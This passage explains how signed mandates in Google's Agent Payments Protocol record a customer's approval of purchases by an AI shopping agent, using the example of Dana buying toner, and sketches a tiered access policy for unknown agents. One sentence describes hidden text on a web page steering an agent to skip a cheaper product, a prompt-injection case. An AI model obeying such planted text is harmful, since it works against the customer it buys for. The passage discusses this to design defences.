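A shop also wants to know whether the customer approved a purchase. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 to provide evidence of this. It relies on mandates, which are signed statements of what a customer has authorised. Suppose Dana may order office supplies and asks an agent to buy printer toner. In the protocol's original version, the purchase goes as follows:

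1. The agent chooses a product and asks the shop for a cart.
2. The shop lists the product, the price of €85 and the delivery terms, and signs the list.
3. Dana's phone or computer shows the cart on a trusted screen. When Dana approves, the device signs a "cart mandate" with a key that the agent can't use.
4. The agent sends the mandate to the shop. A separate "payment mandate" informs the card network and the bank that an agent took part, and whether Dana was present.
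5. The shop and the payment companies check the signatures and decide whether to complete the purchase.

Before going away, Dana can sign an "intent mandate", such as "toner for this printer, up to €90, before Friday". The agent may then buy only what fits the mandate. This brings back the problem of vague instructions, because a mandate for "some office supplies, up to €500" would be just as valid.

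A cart mandate is good evidence that Dana's device approved these goods at this price. If the agent changes the quantity afterwards, the signature no longer matches. The mandate doesn't prove that the agent searched fairly. Hidden text on a page may have led it to skip a cheaper toner, and Dana would have signed without knowing.

The protocol can't force the shop to sell, either. The shop has to produce and sign a cart in the second step, and a shop that doesn't want agents can decline. The bank can also refuse the payment. Both technologies give a service evidence for its decision, but any duty to accept the agent has to come from a contract or the law.

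### Rules for unknown agents

Official guidance is most limited for agents that come from outside. NIST's first project on agent identity excludes agents from untrusted sources, so the supplier won't learn from it how to handle a stranger's software.

The Coalition for Secure AI's general rules, which require checks on the agent, its user and its software, suggest a cautious default. Applied to the portal, they might lead to the following policy:

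| What the agent can show | What the portal allows |
|---|---|
| Nothing | public pages, at a limited speed |
| A signed request from a known operator | public pages, at a higher speed |
| A signed request and a token from Dana | reading Dana's invoices |
| Both, and acceptable evidence about its software | placing orders within the token's limits |

Evidence about the software may be hard to get from a customer's server, so the portal could instead ask Dana to confirm each order on a separate screen, much as the payments protocol does. It should also ask for confirmation of a change of delivery address, even when a well-known agent requests it, because a thief could use the change to redirect every later order.

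Dana's company should get the supplier's written permission before sending the agent, and agree with the supplier on how the agent will identify itself and how fast it may work. The supplier has a reason to agree, because a customer who can't get permission may let an agent use a logged-in browser instead, and the portal would then record every click as the customer's own.
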